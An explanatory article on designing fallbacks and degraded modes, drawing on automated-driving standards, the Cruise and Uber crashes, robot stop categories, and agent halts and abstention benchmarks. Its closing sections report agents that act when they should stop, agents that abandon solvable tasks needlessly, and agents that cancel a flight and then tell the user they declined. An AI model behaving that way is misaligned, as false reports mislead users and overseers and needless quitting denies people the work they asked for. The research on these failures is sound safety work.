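# When the fallback itself is unreliable: designing and checking degraded modes for AI agents

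## What a fallback is and the five things it must do

A fallback is the behaviour a system switches to when it cannot safely continue its normal operation. For example, a driverless car that develops a fault affecting its driving might turn on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help. Or a language-model agent might be moving customer records into a new database when the database starts returning errors that the agent cannot explain. The agent stops writing to the database and sends the administrator a list of the records it has already moved. Neither system finishes its job, but both leave things in a state that someone else can deal with.

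Some fallbacks keep part of the job going. A car may drive on at low speed, and an agent may lose write permission but keep reading. Engineers call this a degraded mode, meaning operation with reduced capability after a fault or a loss of confidence. Either kind of fallback is an engineered system that needs sensors, software, power and time, and it runs only when something else has already gone wrong.

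### The terms that automated driving uses

The car above is an example from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually cite as J3016. The standard defines terms but imposes no requirements on manufacturers. Later papers paraphrase it loosely, so the original definitions are worth having.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a particular driving system, including weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that may drive only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. A vehicle needs a fallback in two cases: when it leaves its ODD, and when a failure in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle prevents the system from driving reliably.

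The boundary of an ODD is less strict than this suggests. SAE International describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. Where the lines have worn away for a short stretch, the feature uses its map and the position of the car ahead instead. When the lines disappear again for longer, it asks the human to take over. The driving system itself determines when a change in conditions requires a fallback, so an error in detecting road conditions can also delay the fallback.

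In the driving vocabulary, a human user performs a fallback by either taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. An automated system performs it by bringing the vehicle to that condition, which is "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the crash risk when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The driving actions used to reach it are called the minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE International has no separate entry for the manoeuvre, but the British standards body BSI uses the term in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) and gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might stop immediately.

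Who performs the fallback depends on the level of automation. The levels run from 0 to 5, and from Level 3 upward the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person, the "fallback-ready user", must be prepared to respond to a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person may take the wheel and carry on, in which case the car never enters a minimal risk condition. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach that condition unaided, even if the passenger is asleep. A Level 5 system must be able to do the same without the limits of an ODD. In a white-out snowstorm, for example, it would pull over and wait.

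Some Level 3 cars can pull onto an empty shoulder by themselves, but they are still classed as Level 3 because they cannot do so in every case that requires it. The standard treats driving and falling back as separate functions, and a system that can do the first may be unable to do the second.

### Why minimal risk does not mean safe

A minimal risk condition is the lowest-risk state that a vehicle can still reach, whereas a safe state must keep risk within a fixed limit. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) defines a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk" and points out that a minimal risk condition may exceed the accepted level of risk.

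Let R(s) be the risk of a state s, and let R* be the highest risk that people accept. Taken literally, the minimal risk condition is the reachable state with the smallest R(s). It is a safe state only if R(s) ≤ R*. If a car loses its steering on a motorway, every reachable state may have a risk above R*. The formal definition is weaker than the literal reading, because it requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. Standards documents also differ on whether "minimal risk condition" and "safe state" mean the same thing. A draft of ISO 21448, which covers the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, treated them as equivalent, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 kept them separate.

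Stolte and colleagues call a system fail-safe when it gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. They call it fail-degraded when it continues below normal performance and remains in a safe state. Both labels apply to a particular combination of faults. A single combination that the designers did not cover invalidates the label for the whole system, so a reviewer who reads "fail-safe" in a design document should ask which faults it refers to.

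The difference between minimal and safe matters in practice for cars that a person drives remotely over a radio link. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, in which a car on an urban road loses its connection and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. The researchers varied the braking force and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback can count as unsafe. The car reaches the stable stop that the definition requires, but it can create danger while braking.

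Regulators now use a more modest phrase, "mitigated risk condition", in the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were adopted in June 2026. The new name does not settle where a vehicle should stop. In April, the standards body SAE commented in *ADS* (2026) that the draft rules did not require manufacturers to report cases where a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe location. The version of the rules that governs international type approval is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that this version will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

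### When the fallback is unavailable

A failure mitigation strategy covers cases where nobody performs the fallback. SAE International defines it as a vehicle function, separate from the driving system, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It applies when a Level 3 user goes a prolonged period without responding to a request to intervene, or when a catastrophic event completely disables the driving system.

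Failure mitigation and a minimal risk condition can look identical to a bystander, who in either case may see a car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, classifies such stops by what still works. If an axle breaks and the driving system commands the stop, the car has reached a minimal risk condition. If a swarm of insects blinds several sensors at once and disables the driving system, the same stop is failure mitigation. A reviewer needs separate evidence for each, because tests of a stop under the driving system's control reveal little about a stop without it.

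A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that the standard defines "minimal risk condition" too loosely. If the term means whatever state the system can reach at the time, then any car that reliably stops, no matter where, reaches one, and the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. The commentary proposes two terms instead. The attainable condition is the best state a particular system can reach, and the expected condition is the state a working system should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road.

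A car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer may be unable to check for a clear path to the shoulder, so the attainable condition is a stop in the lane. But the car can still move and the shoulder is free, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The system has therefore failed, even though stopping in the lane was the best it could do. One drawback of the proposed test, according to the commentary, is that somebody must decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the vehicle. It is still the better test for a reviewer, because a weak design cannot lower the standard it is judged by.

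The labels also differ between rulebooks. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules require a car to enter a mitigated risk condition if its fallback user does not respond. If the car stops automatically in its lane because the user has not responded, SAE International would class the stop as failure mitigation. A statement that a car "reached its MRC" therefore means little unless the manufacturer says which definition it is using.

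### How a language-model agent runs and falls back

A language model produces text, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action through a loop. The harness sends the model the task, instructions and a description of the available tools, such as a database query or an email sender. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness carries out the call, adds the tool result to the record of the run, and sends the longer record back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

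In the database example, the model has no direct access to the database and learns about errors only from the text of the tool results. Designers can therefore put a fallback in either the model or the harness. The model can write a question to the administrator instead of its next call. The harness can refuse a call or end the loop, whatever the model has written. A fallback in the model depends on the same judgement that may just have gone wrong. A fallback in the harness avoids that dependence, but a simple step limit, the agent's nearest counterpart to a failure mitigation strategy, takes no account of the task and may cut off the transfer at any record.

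Agents have four usual fallbacks:

- Stop: the harness carries out no further calls.
- Hand off: the agent passes the task, or one decision within it, to a person or to another agent.
- Abstain: the agent declines to answer or act, or quits a task it should not continue.
- Use a substitute: the agent switches to another tool, another model or a simpler plan.

Stopping and abstaining overlap when an agent quits partway. Abstaining is the agent's own decision, but the harness or a person can also stop the agent.

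A designer can give an agent something like an ODD by listing the tools and accounts it may use and the kinds of request it may handle, but there is no ready equivalent of the road shoulder. If the agent in the example stops, half of the customers are in one database and half in the other, and any program that reads only one database will miss half of them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that an immediate stop can also be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

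### The five stages

A fallback must do five things in order: notice the problem, decide to fall back, carry out the action in time, hold the resulting state, and resume the task or close it. The fallback fails if any step fails, so even if each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have, the whole sequence succeeds only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Published standards do not always cover the whole sequence. The ISO (2024) standard for minimal risk manoeuvres covers the manoeuvre from start to end, but not the methods that detect a problem. BSI's scope statement for a standard in the same field also excludes the decision to begin the manoeuvre. A car could therefore perform the manoeuvre flawlessly on a test track but never start it on the road.

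Noticing a fault is hardest when it triggers no alarm. A slowly drifting sensor still gives plausible readings, and a database tool may return an empty list when it should return an error. Noticing fails if the model then concludes from the empty list that the company has no customers left to move.

The decision commits the system to giving up normal operation in response to a sign of trouble. Designers have to allow for brief disturbances, like the short stretch of worn lane lines, without letting the system wait indefinitely for conditions to improve. An agent fails here if it retries a broken call until it has used up the time and budget it needed for an orderly exit.

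For the action itself, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires the total time for detection and response to be shorter than the time in which the hazard becomes unrecoverable. That is, t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm), where the terms on the left can vary from one occasion to the next. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium describes how a car can fail to meet this condition when its main power fails in stop-and-go traffic and its reserve runs out before it can reach the side of the road.

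A system must then hold the state it has reached, possibly for hours. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends keeping a stopped car still without relying on the car's own power. For an agent, holding can mean keeping the run suspended and protecting its partial work from other programs. Holding fails if a scheduler detects the unfinished run and automatically restarts the agent before anyone has looked at the errors.

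Finally, someone or something must resume the task or close it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires a robot to restore the valid preconditions of its task before normal execution resumes, and treats permission to resume as separate from the recovery. The database agent must therefore compare its old record of the run with the database's current contents. Otherwise, it may overwrite the records that the administrator repaired by hand while it was stopped.

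## Choosing the state the fallback should reach

Choosing the end state before designing the stop makes sense because the state determines how much sensing, power and time the fallback will need. Designers also have to decide how long the system can stay in that state and what must be true before it leaves. For example, a car stopped on a hard shoulder or a half-finished database transfer may be acceptable for ten minutes but not overnight.

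### Stopping manoeuvres for cars

The most detailed published scheme for cars is ISO 23793-1 (ISO, *Intelligent transport systems*, 2024), which sets minimum requirements for the two simplest minimal risk manoeuvres, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). An early proposal for the standard, BSI's *Intelligent transport systems*, defines them by what the car controls. In a straight stop, the car brakes but does not steer, so it may leave its lane on a bend. In an in-lane stop, the car brakes and steers, and it stops in the lane it started in.

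The proposal has three more types, in which the car stops in an adjacent lane, on the shoulder or in a parking lane. The published standard instead groups the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. Type 3 is the adjacent-lane stop in the proposal but the shoulder stop in the scope of ISO's planned second part. A supplier who promises "a type 3 manoeuvre" should therefore say which document the number comes from.

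ISO describes the aim of a minimal risk manoeuvre as stopping in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. The car may break a traffic rule to stop safely, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. It may also switch from one type of manoeuvre to another partway through. A brief halt does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre if the car remains within its operational design domain (ODD) and can still drive. Once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation automatically.

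Brettin and colleagues argue that if a car stops without analysing its surroundings, the stop should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, because any other manoeuvre could also happen to end in a stable stop. This is a sensible test for a reviewer to apply to a straight stop, which a designer may be tempted to build as just a brake command.

### Why one target state is not enough

Stopping on the shoulder requires steering, a view to the side and rear, and enough power to get there. If the designers planned only for the shoulder, a car that loses any of these has no planned state it can reach. Gyllenhammar, Brännström, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a degraded car still has a suitable state within reach. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven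 Architecture* (2026) makes the related point that the functions the hardware must preserve after a fault depend on whether the car is supposed to keep driving in a degraded mode or only to stop.

The commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) gives examples that such a hierarchy might contain, from stopping in place, through an active lane, a narrow shoulder and a wide shoulder, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Under its "expected condition", the car would be outside the active lane except in cases such as a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic or a blizzard that makes a narrow road impassable for everyone.

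A fixed ranking can still give the wrong answer, because the risk of a position depends on the road and on how long the car stays there. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues would judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. One simple way to combine these factors is:

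added risk = f × (m + r × T)

Here f is how often the car makes this kind of stop, m is the risk of the manoeuvre, r is the risk per minute while the car is stopped, and T is the number of minutes until somebody moves it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an in-lane stop has m = 1 and r = 2, while a shoulder stop has m = 4 (the car must cross a lane with a damaged sensor) and r = 0.1. The in-lane stop is better if somebody moves the car within about 1.6 minutes, and the shoulder stop is better if it takes longer. A designer cannot rank the two states without knowing T, even with good data on braking and steering.

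The fallback states a system can reach also limit where it should operate. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote driver to guide it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the remote driver cannot stop the car properly, and neither can the driving system while it is outside its ODD. They propose allowing both automated and remote driving only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. This would exclude some of the places where operators most want remote help, unless the vehicle carries a separate system that can bring it to that condition there.

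### Stopping a robot without dropping the load

Machine builders have a vocabulary for stops that separates ending the motion from cutting the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine) immediately, so the machine's control system does not manage the stop.
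- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop and then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. For a fixed arm with nothing in its grip, category 0 is attractive because it does not depend on the control software that may have failed. The same stop can make a two-legged robot fall, because the robot uses its motors to balance. An arm may also sag or drop its load unless a brake engages or the gripper holds without power.

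Category 2 avoids the fall, but a faulty controller can still move the machine while people are next to it. Category 1 suits a balancing robot only if the controlled phase ends in a posture the robot can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling. The designer therefore has to find such a posture and check that the robot can reach it from every posture the task requires.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several alternatives to freezing, including a controlled retreat, setting down the load and continuing with reduced force. The survey also recommends that force limits, fail-safe brakes and similar protections work independently of general-purpose reasoning. If a robot needs a language model to choose where to put down a pan of hot oil, its safe state depends on that model.

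### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when software leaves an adequate state to reach one that designers rank higher. The car hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Parts of the Exponent report are heavily redacted, and Koopman warns that both reports may present Cruise in the best possible light.

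The pedestrian had walked across the Cruise car's lane on a crosswalk and then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. About 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, a human-driven Nissan struck her at 21.7 miles an hour. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. It then tracked her only intermittently.

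She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21.5 feet ahead. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour. Cruise nevertheless called the impact unavoidable in its public statement on the findings.

A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. One-twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. At 3.8 seconds a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The wheel slip put the software into a degraded mode at 5.8 seconds, and the car slowed gradually and stopped at 8.8 seconds.

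Several errors led to the second movement, which was triggered by a mistake about the point of impact. According to Cruise's recall filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, a collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put based on who or what was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The subsystem classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and Cruise acknowledges that this led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Koopman says the classification relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the car's body was hiding much of the pedestrian from its lidar.

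A mapping error contributed to the decision to pull over. The software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise does not consider the error a leading cause, but correct lane information might have kept the car still, since pulling over achieves little when a car is already at the edge of the road.

The software also lost track of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Without a person in its model of the scene, it had no trigger for abandoning the manoeuvre. When the wheel slipped, the car registered a problem with its own motion but still did not detect that somebody was trapped. The degraded mode did shorten the movement, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

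Finally, the design did not require the car to wait for remote assistance staff before moving again. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the fallback worked largely as designed but acted on a mistaken diagnosis. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff to move again after striking an unclassified object, which the software presumed might be a person.

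A short calculation supports Koopman. Let p be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the benefit of clearing the lane now instead of after a remote check. Moving at once is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × B > p × H. On a city street at night, moving at once may avoid only a minute or so of blocked traffic, while H may be a life-changing injury. Moving would therefore be justified only if p were extremely small, which it is not just after a collision with a possible pedestrian. On a motorway, B is much larger because another car may hit the stopped one, so the same design could reasonably have a shorter wait.

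Koopman suggests that designers may have preferred a quick pullover because the public had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic.

### What a list of bad stops can show

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) review those incidents in *When Stopping Fails*. They gathered publicly documented incidents from news reports, a hearing, San Francisco's transport agency and a California court case, and their table has eleven entries from 2022 to 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In the most recent, a car reportedly stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

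The review sorts the incidents by the part of the driving system that fell short: perception (recognising what is there), planning (deciding what to do) or control (carrying it out). Seven of the eleven entries have two labels. The categories are a rough guide to what engineers might improve, but they are the reviewers' judgements based on brief public accounts. For the car near the shooting, the table suggests planning for emergency corridors and giving responders a way to communicate with the car.

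Treating a stationary vehicle as a minimal risk condition assumes that everyone else can adapt to it, but an ambulance crew may not be able to. When ranking stopping places, designers should therefore count the harm from blocking the road as well as the risk of a crash. A fire station entrance should rank low even if it has plenty of space.

The list cannot provide a failure rate, though, because that would require the total number of stops, or at least the distance driven, and the table includes neither. Eleven bad stops out of a thousand would be 1.1%, while eleven out of a million would be 0.0011%. The entries also aren't directly comparable, since some describe a single event, but the entry from the transport agency covers repeated stops in travel lanes.

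Some entries involve movement rather than stopping, such as cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. One involves a food delivery robot. Two entries, a 2022 television report and a statement at the hearing, describe a car that moved off during a police stop, and they may refer to the same event. Public reports also favour dramatic cases over those where a car parked safely after a sensor fault, so the table is better used as a source of test scenarios than as a measure of safety.

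There is a good case for stopping, and Tandon and colleagues accept one part of it, that stopping reduces immediate crash risk. A stationary car cannot drive into anybody, and continuing with unreliable sensors may be far worse. The case holds when following vehicles have the time and distance to react, nobody urgently needs the space, and the stop is short. It is stronger on city streets than on motorways, where the difference in speed between a stopped car and the traffic is greater. The Cruise crash also supports it, since the pedestrian would not have been dragged if the car had stayed where it was.

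### How long the state must hold

ISO treats keeping a car in its minimal risk condition as a separate function, called standstill management. This function may need power for brakes, lights, sensors and the radio link. On 4 July 2026, robotaxis in San Francisco ran out of battery and were stranded. An electric car with a flat battery cannot drive to a better place even if a remote operator tells it to, so somebody has to charge or tow it.

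When the car stops, its battery must hold at least P × T + E, where P is the power it uses while stationary, T is the longest wait for help, and E is the energy it needs to leave. With invented figures of 1.5 kilowatts, four hours and 2 kilowatt-hours, the car needs 8 kilowatt-hours in reserve. If it usually begins its fallback with only 5 kilowatt-hours, it has to begin earlier or shut down equipment while it waits. T should be based on a bad day, such as a holiday evening with blocked streets, because a problem that strands one car may also delay its rescuers.

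*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to robots. It advises operators to consider the resources needed for a safe recovery before accepting a task, as well as whether the robot can finish it. A warehouse robot with enough charge to deliver a pallet may not have enough to hold the pallet steady if the lift breaks down.

A position can also become less safe without any change in the car, such as when traffic speeds up after a jam clears or other stopped vehicles fill the shoulder. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend ending a minimal risk condition as soon as possible. They also note that a shoulder that suits one private car may be too small for a fleet.

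### What permits leaving it

The rules for leaving a minimal risk condition are less detailed than those for reaching one. Kröger and Brettin report that EU regulation allows a fully automated vehicle to leave the condition only after confirmation that its cause is no longer present. The driving system's self-checks, an operator on board or at a remote station, or both can provide this confirmation. ISO 23793-1, however, always requires human interaction before operation resumes. A car that resumes driving after only its own self-checks could therefore comply with the EU regulation but not with the ISO standard.

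Under national rules in Germany and Switzerland, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes for its return to traffic, and accepts one or chooses another. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance in the EU rules for cases where the cause remains and the car has to leave the road for repair.

The remote operator of a stopped car has three options: return it to traffic, leave it where it is, or "limp" it to a better place with reduced capability. If the car is in a motorway lane, there is a strong reason to move it. But the remote link may fail partway, the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary vehicle to start moving. If the car is on a hard shoulder, the operator usually has more time. Even if the rain that caused the stop has ended, merging from a standstill into fast traffic may be riskier than staying. The cause of the stop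 must therefore be gone before the car leaves, but that alone is not enough to make leaving the right choice.

The evidence for all this is modest. Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre and drew decision trees for five of them, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. The trees can reveal a missing rule or a forgotten case, but because they use yes-or-no questions without probabilities, an operator cannot use them to determine which option is safer. Kröger and Brettin's most useful conclusion is that if an operator would have no acceptable way out of a particular stop, the car should perhaps not drive where that stop might be necessary.

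The Cruise crash shows a gap in these rules. The car's first standstill was not a minimal risk condition, since the software then moved the car to reach one, so a rule about leaving a minimal risk condition would not have applied. Reviewers should check that the exit rule covers any standstill after a collision or serious fault, even if the software does not classify it as a minimal risk condition.

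### An agent halted halfway through a batch of payments

Suppose an agent is paying 200 suppliers through a bank's software interface. The bank has confirmed 83 payments, and the harness has sent the 84th but received no reply when an order to halt arrives. This example assumes that the harness can block the agent's calls, so the halt doesn't depend on whether the model obeys. Blocking them stops new payments, but the company still has to choose which state to leave its accounts in.

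| Choice | What it leaves behind | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 83 payments made, one unknown, 116 not sent | Somebody reruns the whole batch and pays suppliers twice |
| Finish the current payment | 84 made, 116 not sent | The 84th goes through even if its account details are wrong |
| Undo | Up to 84 payments, plus a refund request for each | Some refunds fail, and suppliers receive conflicting messages |
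| Freeze for review | 83 made, one unknown, 116 locked, and a record for a named reviewer | Nobody reviews it before the bills fall due |

Stopping at once and freezing leave the bank account in the same state, but only a freeze keeps the record of the run, prevents other programs from paying the same invoices, and names a person who must act by a deadline. After a plain stop, an accountant who finds 116 unpaid invoices the next day may reasonably start the batch again.

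The payment whose outcome is unknown is the hardest item to handle. If the harness sends it again, the supplier may be paid twice, but otherwise the supplier may not be paid at all. Engineers avoid this dilemma with idempotent actions, which have the same effect whether they are performed once or twice. "Mark invoice 84 as paid" is idempotent, but "send £500 to this supplier" is not.

A payment can be made idempotent if the bank accepts requests that include a key unique to that payment. The bank stores the key, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it returns the original result without moving more money. The harness must save the key before it sends the payment and reuse it for every attempt to pay that invoice. If a restarted agent generates new keys, the bank will treat every request as a new payment. Some services delete keys after a certain time, which limits how long the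 company can leave the batch frozen and still retry safely.

Undoing relies on compensating actions, which offset the effects of earlier ones. A refund compensates for a payment, but it does not restore the previous state exactly. Both transactions remain on the statement, the bank may charge a fee, and the supplier may already have shipped the goods. If 95% of refund requests succeeded, about four of 83 payments would still need to be recovered. The refund requests need keys as well, or a retry could claim the same money twice. Some actions, such as emailing a supplier to say that the account is settled, have no real compensation.

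For most halts, the best choice is to block new payments, look up the 84th payment in the bank's records, and freeze the batch. The lookup is safe because it only reads. Finishing the current payment makes sense if the harness stopped for an unrelated reason, such as reaching its step limit, and the invoice has already passed its checks. Undoing payments should normally wait for a person, since 83 automatic refunds could do more damage than the original problem. A payment to a suspected fraudster is an exception because the company may have only a short time to recall the money.

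Designers can make all four choices easier before the run begins. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that robot planners preserve stable intermediate states and reversible actions, and limit repeated attempts. For the payments agent, this could mean checking all 200 account numbers before sending any money, then paying in groups of 20 and checking the payments against the bank's records after each group. If the agent halts between groups, no payment is left in an unknown state.

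Resuming needs the same care as leaving a minimal risk condition. The reviewer confirms that the cause of the halt is gone and checks the agent's record of the run against the bank's current records, as with the database transfer. The harness then releases only the invoices that are still unpaid, under their original keys. If the bank still cannot confirm what happened to the 84th payment, that payment stays out of the batch until somebody finds out.

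## Deciding when to fall back or abstain

A trigger is the rule that starts a fallback. It can fire too late or never, leaving the system with the problem the fallback was meant to prevent. It can also fire when the task would have gone well, which is called a false trigger, and then the system gives up a good outcome needlessly.

If the payments agent's harness halts the batch whenever the bank takes longer than two seconds to reply, few faulty payments will get through, but it may halt every batch on a busy afternoon. If it instead waits for ten unexplained errors in a row, it will rarely halt without cause, but by then ten payments may have an unknown outcome. A designer who counts only needless halts, or only late ones, will keep adjusting the trigger in the same direction.

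### What a false trigger costs

Both errors have injured people on the road. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The feature delayed braking for one second while the car alerted its safety driver, who began braking only after the impact. At 45 miles an hour, the top speed Uber allowed in its Tempe tests, a car travels 66 feet in that second. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, recorded that the car's factory-fitted Volvo collision avoidance was also inactive, as it always was during Uber's tests.

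Hyundai made the opposite error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) covers 421,078 vehicles whose "conservatively tuned" camera software could brake suddenly, earlier than the driver expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of crashes in which a closely following vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind. These crashes allegedly injured four people. The filing has no count of crashes that the early braking prevented, so it doesn't show whether the software did more harm than good. A similar inquiry into Daimler trucks, NHTSA's *Investigation EA25006*, lists 24 reports of crashes or fires.

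Pilots face the same choice when a warning comes on during take-off. Above a speed called V1, the crew should normally continue, because the remaining runway may be too short to stop. Training slides from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, cover 97 rejected take-offs that ended in an accident or incident. In 55% of them, the crew began to stop above V1. According to the slides, 52% of the 97 could have been avoided by continuing the take-off.

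The Flight Safety Foundation cites an official estimate of 143,000 rejected take-offs worldwide between 1959 and 2003, so the 97 that ended badly are fewer than one in a thousand. Those 97 exclude accidents in which the crew continued but should have stopped. V1 is still a good model for a trigger, since the same warning can justify stopping early in the take-off but not later, when stopping is more dangerous. An agent's first irreversible action can serve as a similar boundary.

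A false trigger usually interrupts an agent's service, and losing that service can be unsafe. If an agent needlessly abandons an order for a hospital's medicines, patients may go without them. Needless requests for help also make urgent ones wait longer, and an operator who has dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss the next one even if it is real, or switch the trigger off.

### Timely, late and excessive abstention

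An agent often stops because the model itself judges that it should. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang) classifies these decisions by their timing. Abstention is timely if the agent stops as soon as it can know that the task is infeasible, delayed if it makes unnecessary tool calls first, and failed if it does not stop within its turn limit. Timely abstention can still take several steps. For example, an agent shopping for a product that the catalogue lacks has to search before it can know that the product is missing, and should stop once the search has shown this.

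The researchers tested 13 agent systems on more than 28,000 tasks in online shopping, command-line work and question answering. They mixed solvable tasks with altered versions that an agent should abandon. Most agents stopped late or not at all. The strongest unmodified agent stopped in time on only 26.7% of the shopping tasks that called for abstention, and no group of models averaged more than 40% in any setting. Larger models were more likely to stop eventually but not necessarily sooner, so a designer cannot count on a bigger model to stop in time. Extra reasoning sometimes made agents stop earlier, but it could also make them less likely to stop at all.

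CONVOLVE improves abstention without changing the model. It analyses 20 complete shopping runs to find the evidence that should have prompted the agent to stop, then condenses the lessons into a short playbook that it adds to the agent's context. Timely abstention rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and eventual abstention from 83.2% to 100%.

An agent that abandoned every task would score 100% too, so anyone who adopts such a playbook should also count the solvable tasks the agent gives up on. Luo and colleagues found that this excessive abstention became more common in the shopping and command-line tests as the runs went on.

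Stopping late is wasteful if the agent has only searched a catalogue, but it can be much worse if the agent has already changed something. In tests reported in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven models cancelled a flight before flagging that the traveller's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs that called for abstention, the agent carried out the critical action and then told the user it had declined.

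Liu and colleagues used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents act when they should abstain or abstain when they should act. Each pair has a sound version and a version with one flaw that should stop the agent, such as conflicting records or a missing tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound version and abstains on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero.

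Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini was better at acting correctly on sound tasks (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Claude), while Claude was better at abstaining correctly on flawed ones (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). A company choosing between them would need both rates for each model, because the better choice depends on which error does more harm in its work.

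When the flaw emerged during the run, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had received the warning sign in a tool result. Better error messages alone may therefore do little for an agent that reads them and continues anyway.

### Giving an agent a way to quit

The simplest way to change this is to tell the agent that it may quit. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks whose instructions left out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

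The researchers compared three prompts. The baseline did not mention quitting, and the second version added that the agent could quit whenever it wanted. The strictest version listed four situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences, and prohibited quitting if a definitely safe action was available or the agent could first gather more information safely. Quitting ended the task with an explanation to the user.

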